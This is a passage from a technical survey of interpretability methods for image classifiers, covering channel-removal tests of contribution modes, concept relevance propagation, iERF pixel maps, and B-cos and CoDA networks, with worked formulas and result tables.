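For each class, Melander and colleagues found the mode that matched it best and removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode. They also tried keeping only those channels. For "black widow", a spider, they removed 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching modes. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else.

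Across the 1,000 classes, this took fewer channels with contribution modes than with activation modes. The researchers also targeted a broader category, dogs, by combining all the modes that matched dogs and removing their main channels from a late layer. The network could then no longer classify dogs but still recognised most other things.

These tests have stronger evidence behind them than most heatmaps do, because they change the network and measure the result. The damaged network probably didn't fail just because its hidden layers received unfamiliar values, the objection that applies to blackened pixels, since such general damage would also have hurt the other classes. However, the researchers found the modes and tested them on the same photographs, so the effects might be smaller on new ones. They also compared contribution modes with activation modes, not with a simple ranking of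 channels by their average contribution to the class, so it is unclear how much the autoencoder adds.

Melander and colleagues tested the channels but judged the accompanying pixel maps only by eye, without a grid test, a pixel-removal test or a weight-randomisation test. The channel-removal results are good evidence that certain channels matter for "black widow", but they do not show that the maps correctly depict what those channels respond to.

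Results were weaker on the vision transformer ViT-B. Removing an entire attention layer or fully connected layer from one block lowered performance by only about 10%, because skip connections carry information past it, so removing a few of its units could have little effect. Contribution modes still affected the target class more selectively than activation modes did. In the deeper half of the network's main stream, activation modes correlated better with the classes than contribution modes did, but removing them hurt other classes more than the target class, so a unit can reliably indicate a class without helping the network choose it.

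### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to produce a separate pixel map for each channel. At a chosen layer, their method sets the relevance of all other channels to zero, then propagates the remaining relevance backwards as usual. For h₁ in the three-pixel network, the epsilon rule with ε = 0 gives (2, −1.6, 0), the same as Melander and colleagues' simple formula, while the alpha-beta rule (α = 1, β = 0) gives (0.4, 0, 0). Both maps sum to the unit's contribution of 0.4, but they distribute it differently across the pixels, so a channel's map still depends on the choice of backward rule.

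The method illustrates each channel with photographs in which it was most relevant to the prediction, rather than those that activated it most. This can distinguish channels that look alike. For example, four channels of a VGG-16 network responded to buttons. For a remote control, the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard keys had negative relevance, while for a laptop the signs were nearly reversed.

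Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the image. Each group of 25 people, recruited online, saw explanations from one method and judged whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
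| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw integrated gradients scored at about chance level but were the most confident group. Concept relevance propagation received the lowest ratings for clarity, although the people who saw it gave the most correct answers. But the participants knew which flaw to look for. Also, no group saw example photographs without attribution maps, so the examples alone might have produced much of the improvement.

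The method also produces many maps. In *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) count about 8,000 for a single image in ResNet-34. They condensed the most relevant ones into ten and compared these with outlines of the features that experts use to tell similar birds apart, such as a wing patch. The ten maps matched the outlines only slightly less well than the larger set did. This small loss is encouraging because the score used the best-matching map for each feature, which favours a large set. However, a user without the outlines would not know which map to pick.

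### Pixel maps for whole feature vectors

Because a single channel may respond to several unrelated things, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) uses the vector of all channel values at one position as its basic unit. It pairs each vector with a pixel map of the image content that produced it, called its instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF).

To build the maps for convolutional networks, they divide each vector among the positions that feed into it. If position i supplies the part pᵢ of a vector v, its share is

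μᵢ = (pᵢ · v) / ‖v‖²

For example, if the vector (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 4), their shares are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. The shares always add up to 1, but a vector that points against v has a negative share. The map for a class combines the iERFs of the last convolutional layer, using weights similar to Grad-CAM's. At each position, the method subtracts the weight's average over all classes, which reduces evidence common to the classes, and then sets negative weights to zero.

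The table shows results for ResNet50 on 752 photographs with outlined objects. Fidelity measures faithfulness, and higher is better in both columns.

| Map | Localisation | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, full resolution | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Grad-CAM, 7 × 7 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| iERF method, 28 × 28 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| iERF method, full resolution | 0.58 | 0.08 |

The method located objects much better than Grad-CAM, but its full-resolution map, which divides the evidence among individual pixels, was less faithful than its coarser one. On VGG16, fidelity was 0.21 for the coarser map and 0.07 for the full-resolution map, compared with 0.18 for Grad-CAM.

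Kim and colleagues also made maps for autoencoder features in a vision transformer. In transformers, the position where a feature is most active may not contain what activated it, because attention mixes information from the whole image. One feature seemed to fire at arbitrary places, but its maps marked three round objects in one photograph, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 in a third. The researchers checked such maps by restoring patches to a blank image in the order the map ranked them. In most layers, the feature's activation recovered faster than when they ranked patches by how active the feature was at each one. This test measures what activates a feature, not how the feature affects the classification.

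Kim and colleagues trace how features combine across layers by approximating each vector as a sum of a few "concept" vectors. In ResNet50, the error of their preferred approximation was 37% to 69% of the vector's length, depending on the layer. A sparse autoencoder did worse in six of the eight layers they report, with errors larger than the vectors themselves. The resulting graph of concepts therefore describes an approximation of the network, and Kim and colleagues do not claim that it formally identifies causes.

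### Networks that align their weights with the image

The methods above explain an ordinary network. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, instead designed a network, CoDA-Net, whose weights depend on the image. Each unit computes

w(x) = g(ABx + b), output = w(x) · x

where A, B and b are learned and g limits the length of w(x) to at most 1. The output can therefore never exceed the length of x, and it gets close to that limit only if w(x) points in nearly the same direction as x. Training rewards a high score for the right class, so it pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that identify the class.

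The whole network reduces to a single matrix for each image, as a ReLU network without biases does, so the contributions add up exactly to the class score. But nothing makes a ReLU network's weights resemble the image.

These contributions did better on the grid test and a pixel-removal test than the other attribution methods Böhle and colleagues applied to the same networks. CoDA-Nets reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as a ResNet-56 at 93.6%. But they took much longer to train, and the researchers' only ImageNet result was 76.5% accuracy on a subset of 100 classes.

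### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, achieved alignment with a simpler change. An ordinary unit computes w · x, which equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w), where cos(x, w) is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. A B-cos unit fixes the length of w at 1 and raises the size of the cosine to a power B:

B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|ᴮ · sign(cos(x, w)) = |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ · (w · x)

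With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear unit. With B = 2, a unit whose cosine is 0.1 has its output cut to a tenth, while a perfectly aligned unit loses nothing. A patch of two pixels, (1, 0.8), shows how this reduces sign oscillation:

| Weights | Cosine | Contributions with B = 1 | Contributions with B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, −0.71), an edge detector | 0.11 | (0.71, −0.57) | (0.08, −0.06) |
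| (0.78, 0.62), aligned with the patch | 1 | (0.78, 0.50) | (0.78, 0.50) |

The edge detector assigns the two pixels large values that nearly cancel, and B-cos reduces its output almost to zero. An aligned unit can't produce this cancellation, because if w = x/‖x‖, pixel i contributes xᵢ²/‖x‖, which is never negative.

The design avoids several other problems. It has no bias terms inside the network, so the contributions are complete, and the ImageNet versions omit max-pooling. Like Oh and Noh's extra output layer, the network learns to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each class. Each pixel has six values, (r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b), so a black pixel can contribute as much as a white one.

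On 3 by 3 grids of photographs, the networks' own contribution maps scored close to the maximum and beat every other method that Böhle and colleagues tried, on the same networks or on ordinary ones. But the researchers smoothed the maps over 15 by 15 pixels before scoring them, to account for negative values, so alignment evidently reduces the mixture of positive and negative contributions without eliminating it.

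Accuracy on ImageNet changed only slightly, falling from 73.3% to 71.7% for ResNet-34 and from 77.3% to 75.4% for InceptionNet, and rising from 69.0% to 69.6% for VGG-11. The networks took up to 60% longer to train and run.

### What the contributions still leave out

A B-cos map describes exactly how the network calculated its score for one image, but it does not predict how the score would change if the image changed. Suppose a unit with B = 2 and weights (1, 0) receives the input (1, 1). Its output is 0.71, and the map assigns all of this to the first value. Setting the second value to zero raises the output to 1, because the input then matches the weights exactly. The map holds the cosine between the input and the weights fixed, but changing the input can change that cosine.

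In the ImageNet versions of B-cos networks, small changes to the image can still change the map suddenly, because the network computes each unit twice with different weights and keeps the larger result. A single map also cannot show whether the network needs two features together or either one alone. Two B-cos networks may rely on different evidence for the same class.

### Converting trained networks

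Training every network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) converted existing ones in *B-cosification*. They adapted the first layer to six colour values without changing its output, set B to 2, removed the biases and trained the network further. Biases mattered a great deal in their results for ResNet-18 on the 3 by 3 grid test, where an evenly spread map would score 11%.

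| ResNet-18 | Accuracy | Grid localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.6% | 21.4% |
| B-cos, trained from scratch | 68.5% | 87.4% |
| Converted, biases kept | 71.2% | 47.2% |
| Converted, biases removed | 71.5% | 87.6% |

Across 12 networks, the converted versions were on average 2.5 percentage points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and matched their accuracy about five times faster. Compared with the original networks, the results were mixed:

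| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

The gains over the originals may come partly from extra training, which lasted up to 90 passes through the data. The strongest original lost 3.6 points.

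Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The converted model's explanations located objects better than Grad-CAM did on the original, and the model remained competitive on images and classes it had not been trained to recognise. *COMIX* (2025) used B-cos networks to explain decisions through prototypes, or representative examples, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extended the design to networks that process graphs.

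As with adversarial training, the new network's maps cannot explain decisions the original network has already made. This matters much less to someone who is free to choose the classifier.

### Naming what a hidden unit represents

In both ordinary and redesigned networks, someone still has to say what the hidden units represent. Achtibat and colleagues found a channel in VGG-16 that helped the network recognise safes by a watermark printed across the photographs. The same channel also responded to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so "thin white strokes" describes it better than "watermark detector". Removing the channel to stop the network from relying on watermarks might also make it worse at recognising pumas.

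Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that their names for channels are subjective and that several channels may encode one concept together. Grouping channels into modes or vectors helps with the second problem, but a person still has to name each group. A mode that matches "black widow" might represent the spider's body, its web or the typical background, and removing its channels would lower accuracy on the class in any of these cases.

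A unit's name is more informative if it predicts how the unit will respond to other images. Böhle and colleagues inspected explanations for five units of a B-cos network, with names such as "wheels" and "eyes", on 100 images per unit and found that the explanations reliably highlighted the named object. This is better than naming a unit from a handful of pictures, but they chose images that activated the unit strongly, so the check cannot show what weaker activations mean or how often the "eyes" unit fails to respond to eyes.
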